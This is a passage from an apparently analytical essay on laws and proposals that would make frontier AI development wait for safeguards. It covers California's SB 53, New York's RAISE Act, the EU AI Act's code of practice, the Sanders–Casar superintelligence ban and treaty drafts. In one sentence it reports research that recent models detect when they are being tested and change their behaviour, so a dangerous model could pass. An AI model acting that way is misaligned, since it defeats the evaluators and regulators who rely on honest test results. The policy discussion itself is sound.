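Another reply, Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts more than he shows about the consequences of a Chinese lead, and finds it unclear how a small advantage in models would become military domination when industry, energy and alliances also matter. If he is right, developers could reasonably slow down by more than their lead. This is less reassuring to someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly, because a small lead might then grow into a large one.

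The companies have partly taken up Sacks's dare, since OpenAI halted a rollout and Anthropic later postponed training its next model. A six-week delay is probably too short to test the objection. A longer one would need China's cooperation, which Trump has shown little interest in seeking. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do anything, "because we're leading".

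## Laws and bills that would make AI development wait for safeguards

A law could bind careless AI developers as well as careful ones, and companies that obeyed it would not have to worry about antitrust suits. By December 2026, though, American and European lawmakers had mostly adopted weaker requirements. California and New York require large developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks. The European Union goes further by letting its officials order a company to withdraw a model. Several proposals would bar companies from training or releasing a powerful model without approval from outside the company, but neither Congress nor the EU has adopted one.

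### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they will recognise dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they will apply. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025). A company may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

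New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also forbids a company to make misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Before these laws, a developer that quietly ignored its own framework mainly risked its reputation.

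Suppose a company's framework forbids it to release a model unless testers fail to extract weapons advice in at least 99 of 100 attempts, and with a new model they fail in only 95. If the company releases the model anyway, the state can fine it. But the company can comply with the law by instead changing 99 to 95, posting the new framework and explaining that the old figure was stricter than the science justified. In terms of the model described earlier, these laws raise the penalty for breaking a promise but barely make it harder to rewrite one.

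The duty to justify a change doesn't require a company to list every change either, so some revisions could go unannounced. Zhu recommends adding a duty to list them. He also describes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which exists alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework's changelog covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three texts, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. A company with two documents can keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one and out of the one it wrote for regulators.

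Legislators in both states first tried to set a condition themselves. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, but Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the original RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement she signed in March 2026 omits the ban. It also leaves out third-party audits and lowers the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

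In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had a point, because a company can't know in advance which risks a court will find unreasonable. Still, courts have long judged whether makers of cars and machinery took reasonable care. The company also could not have edited a standard set by statute, even if it was vague.

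Before a large developer develops or operates a frontier model in New York, it must file a statement with its name, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and pay its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Developers must send the state's new AI office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, so officials may learn of a danger before the public can use the model. The office can also add reporting rules, but the act gives it no power to hold a model back.

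### The EU's test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they are meeting this requirement. Most of the big Western developers signed it, but xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

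Under the code, a signatory defines levels of risk in advance, based largely on what a model can do, and decides which are acceptable. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must first reduce them, and it may have to restrict or recall a model already on the market. This is close to what companies promised in Seoul, and the company still sets the criteria and makes the first judgement. But under the code, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, receives the company's framework, any updates to it and a report on each model, and can disagree.

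Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act when it disagrees with a provider. It can evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million, far more than New York's $3 million. Providers can still release a model without the Commission's prior approval. The act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the duty not to continue development rests more on the code than on the law.

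Under one little-noticed provision, if the Commission raises a serious risk and the provider offers measures to address it, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The provider could then no longer drop the promise by publishing a new version of its framework. This only helps once the Commission has found a problem, but it shows how a regulator could make a voluntary safety promise binding without designing the safeguards itself.

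The EU has also postponed a deadline for AI safeguards. The AI Act sets separate requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider must show that a system meets these requirements before selling it, although in most cases the provider does the assessment itself. Many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards for showing compliance were late and some governments had not yet set up enforcement authorities. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, postponed the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

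The Commission originally wanted the duties to start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, or on a set date if that came first. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around. The EU had good reason for the delay, since it is hard to comply with requirements before the standards are finished. But the delay favours the technology, because companies can keep selling the systems in the meantime. California's nuclear law instead blocks construction until a solution exists.

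The EU had allowed almost exactly the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for new rules, and opponents of the requirements used the time to seek changes. New York's lawmakers replaced the RAISE Act before it took effect. A law may be easiest to weaken after it passes but before it takes effect, when companies can already foresee the cost and nobody has yet benefited from the law.

### Proposals to stop first

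In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most kinds of thinking, and to pause other advanced AI until a new federal department was ready. Three months earlier, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed letting governments block the release of models that do badly in independent tests. An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute and signed by more than 100,000 people called for superintelligence to be prohibited until two conditions were met. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten also proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty", and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft treaty.

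| Proposal | Condition for going ahead | Judge | Default | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar, pause | The department has its staff and has set rules | In effect, the department | Stopped | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| Sanders–Casar, after the pause | A charter for the company and approval of each model before release | The department | Stopped | The same |
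| Amodei | Independent tests find no unacceptable risk in four areas | The government, using the testers' findings | Release after testing, unless the government blocks it | Government blocks or reverses the release |
| Superintelligence statement | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody named | Stopped | None named |
| Conditional treaty | Audits find the risks acceptable | A network of national AI safety institutes | Goes ahead unless the institutes order a pause | Largely up to member states |
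| MIRI draft | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Member states | Stopped above a computing limit | Up to the destruction of hardware |

Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it. The ban on superintelligence is unconditional. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their promises to stop or pause.

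Officials could meet the condition for ending the pause by hiring people and publishing rules, however weak. The 2014 condition for virus research had the same weakness. A president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the posts with people who agreed, while one who liked it could prolong it by leaving some posts empty. The later approvals would give much better protection, but only if the first set of rules was good.

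Sanders introduced an earlier bill in March 2026 that would stop the construction and expansion of large AI data centres. According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the halt would last until Congress passed laws on federal safety reviews, jobs, community approval and the environment. Inspectors can detect construction much more easily than a training run. However, the condition combines several separate disputes, so an agreement on AI safety alone would not end the halt. It also binds Congress less than it appears to, since any majority able to pass the required laws could repeal the moratorium instead.

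A 2025 Senate bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a Department of Energy testing programme. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to Congress.wiki. But a company could comply by taking part in the tests even if they showed its model to be dangerous, unless a later law attached consequences to the result.

Amodei would attach consequences to tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other risks. The government or licensed private testers could run the tests, and the law would need safeguards against political favouritism. He explains that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because it was unclear what form the risks would take, and early rules might have targeted the wrong things. He now compares AI to aircraft,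 but this slightly overstates how strict his outline is, because an airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator certifies it, whereas the government would have to intervene to stop a model. Blocking a release also does little about automated research, which a developer can do with a model that it never sells.

The superintelligence statement is the hardest to apply as written. *Section by Section* (2026), a bill summary, quotes its two conditions, which are strong public support and scientific consensus. Pollsters could measure public support, though someone would still have to decide how much was "strong". Scientific consensus would be harder to measure, because prominent researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous at all, and a few determined dissenters on either side could make it look as if there was no consensus. The signatories may not have needed to settle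 this, since they were trying to build support for a prohibition, but anyone turning the statement into law would have to.

Under the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, models above a computing threshold would face audits, and the institutes could order developers to pause if they judged the risks unacceptable. MIRI's draft relies less on anyone's judgement of a particular model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less computing power than outside experts estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. It would also place most AI chips under monitoring led by the United States and China. Compliance with the limit is easier to check than whether a model is dangerous, but the limit would also stop many harmless projects, and it would gradually become less protective as training methods grew more efficient. As with other treaties, states could leave either one,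 and no government backs either draft.

### What a new president can undo

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they were training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share their safety test results. The order did not require developers to stop work or wait for a reply. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. A proposed regulation that would have made the reports routine never took effect.

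Some of the rest survived. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within a federal standards agency, was renamed and focused more on national security, but it continued to test models by agreement with companies. California and New York also adopted the order's computing threshold. These parts lasted because people other than the president found them useful. Companies wanted government expertise on weapons risks, and state legislators wanted a definition that the industry already knew.

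A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but Congress has not passed one that makes AI development wait for safeguards, and state laws have federal opponents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Trump had recently issued an order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but he can have the Justice Department challenge it in court and ask Congress to override it. This gives companies some reason to hope that their duties will be temporary.

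Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Can anyone tell whether a model is safe?

A rule that makes release depend on safety needs a test of safety, and the current drafts are loosely worded. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or change their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would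 criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. In response to a similar concern, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. The pause does have a computing threshold, but that doesn't settle which existing products the ban would cover. Narrower definitions could remove much of this uncertainty.

The tests are harder to fix. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Giving inspectors full access to a model's weights doesn't solve this, so a dangerous model could still pass the tests.

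Supporters of prior approval can cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025 and can recall them or withdraw permission. Rost rates the agency highly for holding manufacturers to account. But most of those devices do one narrow job, such as reading scans, and reviewers can assess how well they do it. None of them used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The agency's record is good evidence that companies can operate under prior approval, but it does little to show that anyone could certify a frontier model today.

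The Sanders–Casar bill and Amodei's outline differ in what would happen when testers can't tell whether a model is safe. The bill would require the department to approve a model, so an inconclusive result would keep it off the market. Amodei's outline would require the government to find an unacceptable risk before blocking a model, so the same result would allow its release. People who disagree about the two proposals may therefore disagree less about the quality of the tests than about who should bear the consequences when the tests are inconclusive.

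### Permanent delay and foreign rivals

Some people fear that a pause would never end, because it may be impossible to prove a model safe. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban, though he wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. His objection applies better to the ban on superintelligence, which would last until Congress repealed it, than to the pause. But the pause could also drag on, as the one on virus research did after its 120-day deadline passed.

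Congress could set a deadline for the department's rules and require a vote if the department missed it. The pause should probably not expire automatically, because an administration that opposed the law could then end it by failing to appoint anyone. A better arrangement might let developers resume limited work under close inspection if the rules were late. This would give them some relief from official delay without requiring the government to treat every model as safe.

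Foreign competition is a harder problem, since an American law can't stop a Chinese developer. Roll Call reports Casar as saying that some people in the tech industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address foreign competition.

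Sanders and Casar would have the United States seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The data centre bill would block exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. This is issue linkage, because other governments could get the hardware by adopting similar safeguards. It might work on countries that depend on American chips, but it would put less pressure on China, which already faces American export restrictions and is building its own chips.

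China's government requires companies to pass a review before they offer chatbots to the general public. Officials care a great deal about political content, and the review is not designed to prove that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse. Chinese developers have remained serious competitors under this requirement, which suggests that approval before release need not cripple an industry. But it is weak evidence about the effects of a pause in training, which would hold developers back far more.

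Some industry leaders have said they would accept a delay if others did too. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office quotes Hassabis as saying in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei as favouring an attempt to slow down on similar terms. A domestic law could make American companies pause, but not other countries. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would not stop anyone's work, but it might eventually let each side know whether the other had stopped.
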